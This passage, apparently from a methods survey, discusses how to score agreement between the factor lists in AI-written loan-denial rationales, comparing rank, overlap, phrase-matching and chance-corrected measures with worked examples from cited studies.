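Values of p from search research don't suit short rationales. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, used 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 for search results that averaged 978 documents. With p at 0.9 and only three factors, 73% of the weight falls on depths that the rationales never reach. The RBO of A and B could then be from 0.31 to 0.87, depending on which factors might have come next. At p = 2/3, the range narrows to 0.43 to 0.62. If software ignores the later depths, two identical three-factor lists score only 0.27 at p = 0.9.

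A rationale may also tie factors, for example by calling debt and credit history "equally important". Corsi and Urbano show that breaking ties by an arbitrary rule, such as document number, inflates the score, because the tied items end up in the same order in both lists. Sorting tied factors by denial code would also inflate it. Corsi and Urbano give one formula for comparing a list with a reference and another for comparing two lists when neither is the reference. If A tied its first two factors and B stayed the same, RBO at p = 2/3 would be 0.69 with the first formula and 0.75 with the second. The second is better for comparing two runs of a model, because it gives identical lists with the same ties a score of 1.

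The table compares A with four possible lists, using q = 0 for the Kendall similarity and p = 2/3 for RBO:

| List compared with A | Jaccard | Tau, shared factors | Top-k Kendall | Footrule | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, debt, collateral (B) | 0.50 | −1 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Debt, credit, collateral | 0.50 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Employment, credit, debt | 1.00 | −1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
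| Collateral, cash, debt | 0.20 | undefined | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The scores differ on whether A is closer to B or to its own factors in reverse. The top-k Kendall similarity puts B closer, RBO puts the reversed list slightly closer, and the footrule gives a tie. No answer is correct in general, because it depends on how much a different order matters compared with a different factor. An applicant who plans to fix every problem on the list would care mainly about which factors are on it, while one who can fix only the first would care about the order.

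### The same factors in a different order

Real explanations can largely agree on which factors matter but disagree on how to rank them. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a system to predict loan defaults from 32,581 applications and explained it with SHAP and LIME, so the study compares two attribution methods, not two rationales. The methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but Kendall's tau for those eight was 0.43, which means they ranked 20 of the 28 pairs in the same order. They shared one of their top three features, and LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

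Neither result is very secure with so few features. A tau at least that far from zero would occur about 18% of the time if the two orders were unrelated. The system had 17 features in all, so two random sets of ten would share about six, and eight or more about 5% of the time.

Pratama and Tseng also used SHAP alone to explain each of the five models that made up the system. On average, two of these models shared 86% of their top ten features, not much more than the 80% that SHAP and LIME shared. But the models agreed much more on order than SHAP and LIME did, with an average tau of 0.78.

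In lists written by language models, Pawar and colleagues similarly found more overlap between models when the task was rating prompts than when it was matching clients to advisors. Agreement on the order of the shared factors was lower for prompts (0.776) than for advisors (0.873). The order figures exclude pairs of models that shared fewer than two factors, which are the pairs that disagreed most. Reporting overlap, order and the number of shared factors separately is more informative than reporting a combined score.

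### Reading direction from the text

Direction is often explicit in the text, but some sentences are much clearer than others:

| Sentence in a rationale for a denial | Direction |
|---|---|
| "Monthly debt payments are too high." | toward denial |
| "Despite a steady income, the applicant cannot cover the payments." | income: toward approval |
| "We considered the length of residence." | unclear |
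| "The recent job change did not affect the decision." | none, so not a factor |

An extractor needs a label for factors whose direction is unclear, so that it doesn't have to guess. Assuming that every factor in a denial counts toward denial is reasonable for a list under the heading "reasons for denial" but wrong for a rationale that weighs strengths against weaknesses. Pratama and Tseng's results suggest that relying on common sense, such as the idea that income helps an applicant, is also risky. Across 100 loans, the SHAP score for income had its more common sign only 53% of the time. They suggest that the same income can lower the risk of a small loan and raise that of a large one. Even the most consistent features had their usual sign in only 79% of cases.

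Researchers also have to specify what a factor's direction is relative to. If an extractor records whether a factor supports the decision, then "good income" in an approval and "low income" in a denial both count as support, and the two rationales appear to agree. Researchers can avoid this by recording whether each factor counts toward denial, whatever the decision was.

The 2023 ChatGPT study shows how the two meanings can be confused. Its prompts defined negative scores as negative sentiment. In a positive review that praised a film's "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier", ChatGPT gave "conflicted" a score of −0.5 when it explained first and 0.8 when it decided first. In another example where it decided first, it called a review negative but gave no word a score below zero. In both cases where it decided first, it seems to have reported how much each word mattered but not the direction.

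Blumer and colleagues included the direction in the factor's name. If a model compared two numbers and chose the smaller, the extractor had to write "Smaller", never "Larger" or "Size". Two traces that used size to make opposite choices would therefore share no factor. This prevents false agreement, but it hides that both traces used size. The second list also leaves out anything that counted against the chosen option. In a loan denial, the same rule would leave out steady income that the model considered but found insufficient.

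### What a list without directions hides

Pratama and Tseng give an example of how much information can be lost. Their system averaged the SHAP and LIME scores and gave the four strongest factors, with their signs, to the small language model phi-2, which wrote a rationale. One applicant, a 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000, wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The system estimated a 94% chance of default.

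The researchers compared the rationale with the scores of six features. The size of the loan and two features describing home ownership raised the risk, while the applicant's income, age and purpose for the loan lowered it. The rationale cited age, income, home ownership and the loan's purpose as raising the risk. It therefore reversed the direction of age, income and purpose, and it omitted the size of the loan, which had by far the highest score. This is one case with a very small model, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

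The explanations agree fairly well on factor names alone. The rationale mentions four of the six features, for a Jaccard index of 0.67. If entries must match in both factor and direction, only renting matches. The two lists then have nine distinct entries between them, and the index falls to 0.11.

Counting this way penalizes a contradiction more than an omission. A factor that only one rationale cites adds one unmatched entry, while a factor that both cite in opposite directions adds two. That seems right for a loan, since an applicant can cope more easily with an incomplete list of reasons than with two explanations that disagree about whether income is a strength or a problem.

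## Deciding when two phrases name the same factor

Someone has to decide which entries in two lists match before scoring them. One matching error can change the result more than the choice of score does. Rationales A and B from the denied mortgage cite four distinct factors between them and share two, for a Jaccard index of 0.5. If the matching step misses one of the shared factors because the rationales word it differently, the index falls to 1/5, or 0.2. If it wrongly treats A's employment history and B's collateral as the same factor, the index rises to 1.

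### Synonyms and levels of detail

Some phrases differ only in wording. In a loan denial, "high debt load" and "debt-to-income ratio" usually both mean that the applicant owes too much for their income, so merging them loses little. Other phrases differ in how specific they are. "Finances" includes "debt", which includes "48% of income goes to debt". Whether these count as the same factor depends on the level of detail the researcher chooses.

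Suppose one rationale reads: "Debt payments take up 48% of monthly income, and the applicant has only $2,000 in savings." Another reads: "The applicant still owes $31,000 on a car loan and made two late payments last year." In a small factor tree, "finances" divides into debt, savings and credit history, and each of these divides into specific facts. The same two rationales can then have three different scores:

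| Level | First rationale | Second rationale | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific facts | 48% of income goes to debt; $2,000 in savings | $31,000 car loan; two late payments | 0/4 = 0 |
| Topics | debt; savings | debt; credit history | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Broad heading | finances | finances | 1/1 = 1 |

Broader factors can lower the score as well as raise it. If a researcher combined debt and credit history into "credit risk", A would cite credit risk and employment, and B would cite credit risk and collateral. Their score would fall from 0.5 to 0.33, because two shared factors would have become one.

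An extractor may also name factors at different levels of detail, writing "finances" for one rationale and "high debt" for the other. Counting these as a full match overstates the agreement, since an applicant who reads only "finances" wouldn't know to pay down a car loan, but counting them as unrelated understates it. A researcher can replace "high debt" with the broader "finances" before scoring. Going the other way would mean guessing that "finances" referred to debt.

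### Matching by spelling

The strictest method counts two entries as the same factor only if their text is identical, so it treats almost every rewording as a different factor. It rarely merges entries that should be separate, though it would match "income" cited as a strength with "income" cited as a weakness.

Researchers can loosen exact matching by first normalizing the labels: converting them to lowercase, removing punctuation and word endings, and replacing known synonyms with a standard term. "Late payment" then matches "Late payments", but it matches "missed installments" only if the synonym list links the two.

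A third option is to accept phrases whose spelling is similar enough. The Ratcliff–Obershelp algorithm finds the longest run of characters that two phrases share, then searches for more shared runs on either side of it. The score is twice the number of matched characters divided by the total number in both phrases. With a threshold of 0.6, the method would match "high debt load" with its opposite, "low debt load" (0.74), but not with its synonym, "debt-to-income ratio" (0.35).

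Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis (2026), in *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code*, used this ratio and threshold to test a system that helps engineers write design documents. They chose ten records of past decisions from Semantic Kernel, a Microsoft software project, and gave the system only the original problem from each. They compared the options the system listed with those the engineers had listed. The overlap was 0 for all ten records, even though a model used as a judge rated four of the ten decisions as matching.

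In one of the matching records, both the engineers and the system decided to let models call outside functions without changing the software's shared interfaces. The closest pair of options had a similarity of only 0.42, the highest in the study. In another record, the engineers declined to build a database connector and the system chose to build one. The overlap was 0 in both records, so it couldn't distinguish the same decision from the opposite one.

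Differences in wording only partly explain the zeros. The judge, which came from the same company as the model under test, rated the options themselves as divergent in eight records and partly overlapping in two. Krijgsman and colleagues also point out that the engineers' lists included the chosen option while the system's lists contained only rejected ones, so an option that both sides chose could never match. Even matching options wouldn't show that the reasons matched, since two engineers can consider the same options and choose between them on different grounds. Still, the threshold was too strict even for the researchers' own example of two phrases that should match, "Use Maven" and "Adopt Maven as build tool", which have a ratio of only 0.35.

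### Embeddings and opposites

Embeddings can match phrases that have no words in common. Researchers compute the cosine similarity of two phrases' embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, and merge the phrases if it exceeds a threshold. However, phrases with opposite meanings often have very similar embeddings because they are about the same topic.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. Cao repeated the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. For pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, the negation was closer than the other sentence in 52% of cases.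 For pairs rated above 0.8, the other sentence was closer in only 77%.

Later work found the same problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two long sentences that differ only by the words "very well" and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. In *CaseFacts* (2026), a study of legal claims, contradictory pairs mostly had similarities of about 0.7 or more, and overlapping pairs mostly had 0.8 or more. Any threshold low enough to catch most of the overlaps would also merge many contradictions. The study used embeddings only to narrow down the pairs, then had a language model judge the rest.

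This weakness matters less if the extractor records a factor's direction separately, because "steady income" and "unsteady income" then both belong under "income", with opposite directions. It matters much more if the direction is part of the factor's name, as in the study by Blumer and colleagues, where "Smaller" and "Larger" had to remain separate factors.

Thresholds also don't transfer between embedding models. For sentence pairs that people had rated as very dissimilar, most of the models Cao tested gave similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family gave 0.6 to 1. A threshold of 0.7 could work for one model but merge unrelated factors under another. Researchers need to set the threshold using hand-labeled pairs from their own study and check how much it affects the final score. The effect is sometimes small. In the clinical graph study, Patel found that matching findings by embedding,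 at a threshold of 0.85, raised the overlap between similar cases only from 0.002 to 0.003.

### Asking a model whether two factors are the same

A language model can also judge each pair of phrases directly. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses a model for this because a score based on shared words would be zero for "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which the paper treats as identical in meaning. A historian might distinguish between them, which is another example of the granularity problem.

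The closest large-scale test comes from medicine, where researchers match concept names across vocabularies. Like factors, these names are short labels. For example, "lateral rectus nerve" and "abducent nerve" are the same nerve. *GenOM* (2025) describes a system that writes a definition for each concept and uses embeddings to find the ten nearest candidates in the other vocabulary. Qwen2.5-32B then answers yes or no when asked whether each pair refers to the same real-world entity. The system keeps a pair if both the probability of "yes" and the cosine similarity are high enough, and adds any matches that simpler programs find by comparing strings.

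The table compares it with a string matcher and an embedding-based system. Each cell gives the system's precision and then its recall.

| Concepts | Strings (LogMapLt) | Embeddings (BioSTransMatch) | Model as judge (GenOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumors | 0.951 / 0.517 | 0.289 / 0.663 | 0.747 / 0.804 |
| Drugs | 0.996 / 0.599 | 0.584 / 0.844 | 0.957 / 0.622 |
| Diseases (OMIM and ORDO) | 0.940 / 0.252 | 0.312 / 0.586 | 0.834 / 0.643 |

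The string matcher made few wrong merges but missed between 40% and 75% of the true matches. The embedding system found more of them, but most of its proposed matches for tumors and diseases were wrong. GenOM had the best balance, though it found barely more true matches for drugs than the string matcher did. The systems differ in more than their matching method, so the table is only a rough guide to how the methods would perform on factors.

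Model judges sometimes match phrases that differ in meaning and sometimes fail to match phrases that share one. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, a judge with 4 billion parameters differed from one with 235 billion by 1.4% on average, but it tended to reject less obvious rewordings. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), models scored sets of five responses by how the responses grouped by meaning. Their scores exactly matched the consensus of two experts on 66% of 100 sets and came within one point on 91%.

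A judge in *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) was too lenient when comparing pairs of reasoning traces. It gave the same label as most human annotators only 42% of the time and never used the label "substantially different". In one pair, one trace ruled out every other option in a multiple-choice question while the other went straight to the answer. All the annotators called the traces substantially different, but the judge called them the same. Comparing two short factors should be easier than comparing two whole traces, but a judge this lenient might also merge factors that are only related, such as a short job history and a low income.

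Yes/no judgments can also be inconsistent. A judge model might match "48% of income goes to debt" with "high debt", and "high debt" with "weak finances", but not the first with the last. If researchers merge every chain of matches, all three become one factor. It helps to ask a more specific question, as Reber and colleagues did when they tested whether cruxes shared evidence. For a loan denial, the judge could decide whether the same action by the applicant would fix both problems.

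### One match per factor

Even a good matcher can inflate the agreement score if one factor can match several others. Suppose one rationale cites only "weak finances" and another cites high debt, low savings and late payments. A lenient matcher might match "weak finances" to all three. Every factor on both lists would then have a match, and the rationales would appear to agree perfectly.

*A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction* (2023) describes the possible matching rules. Each item can have at most one match, items on one side can have several, or there can be no limit. With one-to-one matching, "weak finances" can match only one of the three factors, so the Jaccard index is 1/(1 + 3 − 1), or 0.33.

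Krijgsman and colleagues' formula for their overlap score has no such limit. It divides the number of matching pairs by the number of distinct entries across both lists, which gives 3/4, or 0.75, in this example. If two lists each had three differently worded factors and every factor on one list matched every factor on the other, the score would be 9/6, or 1.5, on a scale that should stop at 1. The missing limit did not affect their results, since no pair in the study matched.

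One-to-one matching still leaves a choice of which pairs to match. In this invented example, the threshold is 0.7:

| | "debt" | "monthly payment burden" |
|---|---|---|
| "monthly debt payments" | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| "total amount owed" | 0.80 | 0.40 |

A *greedy* method takes the most similar pair first, which is "monthly debt payments" and "debt". The remaining two phrases score only 0.40, too low to count as a match, so it finds one match. *Maximum matching* considers all possible pairings and finds two matches, by pairing "monthly debt payments" with "monthly payment burden" and "total amount owed" with "debt". *KOIOS* (2023), a method for searching large collections of sets, combines maximum matching with a similarity threshold. The computing time for maximum matching grows with the cube of the list length, which is a problem for database columns with thousands of entries but not for rationales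 with a handful of factors.

### Partial credit and similar features

So far, each pair of factors either matches or doesn't. A *soft Jaccard index* gives partial credit instead. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *SilkMoth*, define it using M, the largest total similarity that one-to-one matching can achieve:

soft Jaccard = M / (|A| + |B| − M)

Here |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two lists, and any pair below the threshold counts as 0. Dividing M by the length of the shorter list gives a soft version of the overlap coefficient.

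If two three-factor lists have two matching pairs, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.9, M is 1.7 and the soft index is 1.7/4.3, or 0.40. Counting each match as 1 would give 0.50. The soft index is lower because it penalizes differences in wording, even when the rationales cite exactly the same factors. For example, if all three pairs matched with a similarity of 0.8, the soft index would be 0.67 rather than 1.

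Once a researcher has decided that two phrases name the same factor, it is usually better to count them as a full match than to give partial credit. A similarity of 0.8 often means that the phrases name the same factor in different words, and partial credit makes sense only if it means that two factors partly overlap. In an example from Deng and colleagues, "50 Vassar St MA" and "50 Vassar Street MA" are the same address. Their similarity is 0.60 by shared words and 0.79 by character edits.

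Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, faced a related problem with algorithms that select features for a predictive model. Two genes may rise and fall together so closely that an algorithm picks one in the first dataset and the other in the second. An ordinary overlap score counts this as instability, although the algorithm has chosen nearly the same information both times. Their adjusted measure for two lists is

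(s + a − e) / (√(|A| × |B|) − e)

where s is the number of identical features, a is the number of further matches between similar ones, and e is the average of s + a for random lists of the same lengths. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For more than two lists, they average the score over all pairs. Since e depends on which features resemble each other, they estimated it on real data by drawing 10,000 random pairs of lists.

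Suppose there are seven possible factors in three groups. Three concern debt (the debt-to-income ratio, total debt and monthly payments), two concern credit (late payments and credit score), and two concern employment (time in the job and gaps in employment). Factors in the same group count as similar. One rationale cites the debt-to-income ratio and late payments. The table compares it with three others:

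| Other rationale cites | Jaccard | Corrected, identical factors only | Corrected, similar factors too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total debt, late payments | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Late payments, time in the job | 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.09 |
| Total debt, time in the job | 0 | −0.40 | −0.09 |

The adjustment raises the first score to 1 but lowers the second from 0.30 to −0.09. Two random lists of two factors share 0.57 identical factors on average, but they have 1.08 matches when similar factors also count, so a single match is slightly fewer than chance would produce. Looser matching can therefore lower a chance-corrected score. The calculation assumes that all seven factors are equally common, which is rarely true of real rationales.

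Bommert and Rahnenführer tested four ways of counting matches between similar features on all 16,384 possible pairs of lists drawn from seven features, and the results were almost identical. They recommend the fastest, SMA-Count, which counts the unshared features on each list that resemble one on the other list and takes the smaller count. This can give a higher count than one-to-one matching. If one rationale cites two debt factors and one credit factor, and the other cites one debt factor and two credit factors, all different, SMA-Count can find three matches where one-to-one matching finds two. SMA-MBM, which uses maximum matching, is probably the better choice for rationales because speed hardly matters for such short lists.

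The tests on real data used correlation to measure similarity, which suits prediction better than explanation. Late payments and high card balances may often occur together, so a model could use either one to predict default, but an applicant would have to address them differently.

### Agreement over larger units

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, tested whether comparing larger units raises agreement. They used six attribution methods to explain how DistilBERT judged whether one sentence followed from another. First, they compared the tokens that each method ranked as most important. Then they compared *spans*, short grammatical phrases such as "the ships", and counted a span as selected if a method had picked any token in it.

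Mean agreement between pairs of methods was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans. The minimum on this scale is 0.5, because a token that only one method selects still counts as half. Doubling the score and subtracting 1 gives a Jaccard index of 0.22 for tokens and 0.38 for spans.

Comparing spans does remove some differences that hardly matter. Kamp and colleagues looked at two-word phrases, such as "the ships", that two gradient methods had both selected. Within these phrases, one method nearly always picked the noun, while the other picked "the" about half the time. Few people would call that a different explanation. But the researchers warn that in other tasks, the choice between a noun and its modifier can matter a lot. It matters for loans, where "secured debt" and "unsecured debt" are different concerns.

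It is less clear that spans raise agreement beyond chance. Random selections of four tokens per example scored 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for spans, which is 0.07 and 0.12 below the methods' scores. But the methods selected more than four tokens on average. When the researchers instead shuffled each method's own scores, the baselines rose to 0.56–0.60 for tokens and 0.64–0.69 for spans. The methods beat the averages of these baselines by only about 0.03 at both levels, so most of the increase from 0.61 to 0.69 may come from spans being easier to match.

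The difference appears much larger for images. Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP when comparing whole regions of an image, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad when comparing single pixels. But these are different pairs of methods, so the difference can't be attributed to granularity alone. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also disagreed strongly on COMPAS, which has only seven features. Adding up each method's pixel scores within each region would show how much the same two methods agree at both levels.

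### Shared words and shared meaning

Measured agreement between the same justifications can also depend on how researchers compare their wording. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, seven models read managers' answers to analysts' questions on 1,946 earnings calls, scored each text on measures such as sentiment and political risk, and briefly justified their scores. Depending on what the models were scoring, the average Jaccard index for the words in two models' justifications was between 0.15 and 0.31, while the average cosine similarity was between 0.41 and 0.73.

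Neither range measures how many factors the models shared. For sentiment, the models ranked the calls similarly, with an average correlation of 0.85, and their justifications had a cosine similarity of 0.69, which the study describes as only moderate overlap in meaning. But some embedding models give even unrelated sentences a similarity above 0.6, so 0.69 is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same embedding model.

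Matching factors doesn't always show whether two rationales agree. After a call by the retailer Best Buy, OpenAI's model gave political risk a score of 0.75 and cited the discussion of import tariffs. Alibaba's Qwen noted the same discussion but gave a score of 0.00 because it concluded that the tariffs didn't indicate significant political risk. A matcher would correctly find "tariffs" in both justifications and count this as agreement, unless the extractor had already removed factors that the model dismissed.

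### What a closed list hides

A closed factor list removes differences in wording, but it can also hide differences between the factors themselves. When Pawar and colleagues gave models fixed names to choose from, far fewer of their answers changed between runs. Some of that drop could come from the fixed names hiding real changes, because two different facts about a client can fall under the same name.

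The denial codes leave out much of this detail. Code 3, credit history, could refer to late payments, a bankruptcy or a record too short to judge. An applicant with late payments may need to set up automatic payments, while one with a short record can only wait. Two rationales that cite code 3 for these different reasons would count as a perfect match on that factor.

A closed list can also miss factors. *Judge AI* checked whether the reasons from GPT, judges and students referred to precedent, statute or policy. It calls its definition of policy "potentially underinclusive" and kept it only to match an earlier experiment. Two rationales could agree on all three categories and still rely on different precedents, or on different reasons that fit none of those categories.

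A closed list also doesn't guarantee that different models will apply it the same way. In one task in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, the models counted specific items in seven named categories, including people, dates and percentages. On the same calls, the median count was 12 for OpenAI's model and 100 for Google's Gemini. The counts had a rank correlation of 0.43, so the models agreed somewhat on which calls were more specific but not on what to count.

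A two-level list avoids some of these problems. The extractor records a topic from a closed list and the specific fact in the rationale's own words, and researchers score each level separately. In the example of the savings account and the car loan, the topics score 0.33 and the facts score 0. A high topic score with a low fact score may mean that the rationales cite different facts about the same topics, or that the matcher is missing rewordings. To find out which, people can label a sample of phrase pairs, including opposites and pairs of broad and narrow factors, and count how often the matcher wrongly merges or splits them.

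## Long lists, generic factors and chance agreement

Two randomly chosen lists of denial codes will often share some codes, and longer lists will share more. An overlap of 0.40 between two rationales can therefore be strong evidence of agreement or no evidence at all, depending on how many factors each one cites and how common those factors are. If a model cites debt, credit history and collateral in every denial, its rationales will often overlap with others, whatever the applicant's circumstances.

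### How much unrelated lists share

Suppose two lists each contain k distinct factors drawn at random from n possible ones. Each factor on the first list has a k/n chance of being on the second, so the lists share k²/n factors on average. For lists of different lengths, the average is the product of the lengths divided by n.

Rationales A and B from the denied mortgage each cite three of the nine codes, so they would share one code on average by chance (3 × 3/9). They share two. Rationale C cites six codes, so A and C would share two on average by chance (3 × 6/9), and they share three. Both pairs share one more code than expected by chance.

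The chance level of the Jaccard index takes a little more work, because the index isn't proportional to the number of shared factors. If each list has two codes, there are 36 possible second lists. Of these, 21 share nothing with the first list, 14 share one code (an index of 1/3) and one is identical (an index of 1). The average is (14/3 + 1)/36, or 0.16. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

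| Codes on each list, out of nine | Shared by chance | Average Jaccard index | Lowest possible index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 5.44 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

An average index of 0.40 is what unrelated five-code lists would produce, but it is well above chance for two-code lists.

The chance level for feature agreement is k/n, which is 0.71 for the top five of seven features in the COMPAS experiment. It approaches 1 as k approaches n.

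In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) found this effect in real attributions. Agreement between methods generally rose as k, the number of top-ranked tokens compared, neared the number of tokens in the text. They note that earlier studies of disagreement had not accounted for this. Their texts averaged 21 tokens but ranged from 5 to 113. Two random lists of four tokens have an average Jaccard index of 0.12 in a 21-token text and 0.68 in a five-token text, so a fixed k makes agreement look better on short texts.

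As a remedy, they let k vary with the text and the method. They listed a token if its score was higher than both its neighbors' scores and above the average for the text. The lists averaged 4.5 tokens for one version of SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, while people had highlighted about four. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input then agreed better with the other methods than they had with k fixed at 4. However, the improvement for Gradient × Input was 0.10 over a fixed k of 1 but only 0.01 over a fixed k of 5, and there was none over larger values of k. Some of the gain may therefore come from the longer lists. Free-text rationales also vary in length, so an average score mixes pairs with different levels of chance agreement.

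### When padding a list pays

Adding a factor to a list can raise or lower its Jaccard index with another list. Suppose the lists share r factors and have u distinct factors between them, for an index of r/u. If the added factor is on the other list, the index rises to (r + 1)/u. If it isn't, the index falls to r/(u + 1). The two outcomes balance when the probability that the other list contains the factor is

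r / (r + u + 1).

For A and B, the break-even point is 2/7, or 29%. If half of all denials cite some factor that A leaves out, adding it to A would raise the expected index from 0.50 to about 0.58, even if the factor had nothing to do with this applicant. Adding a factor that only 5% of denials cite would lower the expected index to about 0.42, even if it was the real reason. The plain Jaccard index therefore favors generic factors. The break-even point is lower when agreement is poor. If two lists share one factor out of five, their index is 0.20, and an added factor needs only a 14% chance of a match to break even.

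The length of the other list matters too, because a long list is more likely to contain whatever the model adds. The next table shows the chance level and the highest possible index for random lists of two and five codes.

| Lengths of the two lists | Average Jaccard index by chance | Highest possible index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

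Length thus raises the score between two long lists but lowers the score between a long list and a short one. A model that cites five codes, including both of the codes on a two-code list, scores only 0.40 against it, the same as two unrelated five-code lists. Two models that cite many codes may therefore appear to agree with each other better than either agrees with a loan officer who cites few, even if both models found every reason the officer gave. The overlap coefficient removes the penalty for comparing a long list with a short one, but it still inflates the scores of long lists, since a random six-code list averages 0.67 against any shorter one.

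### Subtracting chance

The usual correction measures how far agreement has moved from the chance level toward its maximum:

(observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, applied this to algorithms that choose features for a predictive model and may choose different ones on each run. She wanted an index that rises with the number of shared features, has fixed limits, and stays constant on average for random lists. If both lists have length k, the maximum number of shared features is k and the expected number is k²/n, so the index becomes

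(rn − k²) / (k(n − k)).

A score of 1 means the lists are identical, and 0 means the overlap expected by chance. A and B score (18 − 9)/(3 × 6), or 0.50. This equals their Jaccard index, but the two measures usually differ. In the COMPAS experiment, sharing four of the top five features gives a feature agreement of 0.80 but a corrected score of 0.30, and sharing three gives a corrected score of −0.40. The researchers' cutoff for a non-trivial disagreement, a feature agreement of 0.75, corresponds to a corrected score of 0.13, so an average just above the cutoff would have been little better than chance.

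To test the corrected index, Kuncheva generated ten random orderings of ten features and compared their top k features for every k. The corrected index stayed near zero throughout, while the Jaccard index rose with k. A third score, which also counts features that both lists leave out, was high for short and long lists and lowest in between.

Negative scores need some care because the lowest possible score depends on the lengths of the lists. Two lists of three factors out of nine can't score below −0.50, while two lists of five can reach −0.80. The index is also undefined if the lists are empty or contain every factor.

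The choice of n is a bigger problem for rationales. If no lender in the data ever used two of the nine codes, a researcher could reasonably set n to seven, and the score for A and B would fall from 0.50 to 0.42. With an open list, nobody knows how many factors the model could have named. Setting n to 100 gives 0.66, and as n grows the score approaches 2/3, the uncorrected share of factors in common. The correction then has almost no effect, even though models with an open list can repeat the same few factors in every case. Counting the distinct factors in the whole set of rationales gives a definite n, but a single misread label increases it.

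### Lists of different lengths

Kuncheva's index requires lists of equal length. Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2024) compare such measures in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection* and note that the Jaccard and Dice scores accept lists of different lengths but don't correct for chance. They consider handling different lengths optional, because researchers often fix the number of features in advance. For rationales, it is close to essential unless the prompt specifies how many factors to cite.

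*Cohen's kappa*, a standard statistic for agreement between two people who label the same items, is one solution. Here the items are the nine codes, and each rationale labels each code "cited" or "not cited". A and C both cite three codes and both omit three, so they agree on 6/9. A cites 3/9 of the codes and C cites 6/9, so by chance they would both cite a code with probability 3/9 × 6/9 and both omit it with probability 6/9 × 3/9. The expected agreement is the sum, 4/9, and kappa is (6/9 − 4/9)/(1 − 4/9), or 0.40. For A and B, the observed agreement is 7/9 and the expected agreement is 5/9, so kappa is 0.50. Kappa counts codes that neither list cites, but subtracts the amount of this agreement expected by chance.

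Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, proposed a measure that handles any number of lists of any lengths. They checked 15 existing measures against five requirements, including a correction for chance, and none met all five. Their own measure starts from the share of lists that cite each factor. If this share is p, the factor's variance across M lists is

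s² = M/(M − 1) × p(1 − p),

which is zero if every list cites the factor or none does. They then calculate

1 − (average s² over all n factors) / ((k̄/n)(1 − k̄/n)),

where k̄ is the average length of the lists. For two lists, s² is 0.5 for a factor that only one of them cites and 0 for any other. A and C differ on three of the nine codes and have an average length of 4.5, so they score 1 − (1.5/9)/0.25, or 0.33. A and B score 0.50.

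| Score | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overlap coefficient | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Measure for any lengths | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Both corrected scores rank B above C, but the Jaccard index does not. The two scores differ because Cohen's kappa takes each list's length as given. The newer measure, which equals *Fleiss' kappa*, pools the lengths and treats the difference between them as disagreement. As a result, two random lists of different lengths don't average exactly zero on the newer measure. For lists of three and six codes out of nine, the average is −0.11. The average moves closer to zero as the number of lists grows.

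Neither measure fully removes the penalty for length. Because C contains all of A, 0.40 is the highest kappa that any three-code list can have with a six-code list. A researcher could instead set the maximum number of shared factors to the length of the shorter list. A and C would then get (3 − 2)/(3 − 2), or 1, even though C cites three codes that A doesn't. Nogueira and colleagues reject measures that give a perfect score to lists that aren't identical.

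Their measure is particularly useful for many runs of the same model, because it comes with confidence intervals. It also separates Model X, which alternated between two unrelated explanations, from Model Y, whose explanations varied but always overlapped. Both had a mean Jaccard index of 0.40 over six runs, but with nine possible factors, Model X scores 0.10 and Model Y scores 0.33. The scores differ because the measure depends on the average number of shared factors, which is 1.2 for Model X and 1.7 for Model Y, while the Jaccard index gives extra weight to perfect matches. The correction for chance doesn't contribute to the difference, because both models cite three factors in every run.

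Nogueira and colleagues also borrow a verbal scale, in which scores below 0.40 are "poor" and those from 0.40 to 0.75 are "intermediate to good". Agreement between A and C would be "intermediate to good" by Cohen's kappa and "poor" by the newer measure. With lists this short, such labels depend more on the choice of statistic than on the rationales.

### Why equal odds miss generic factors

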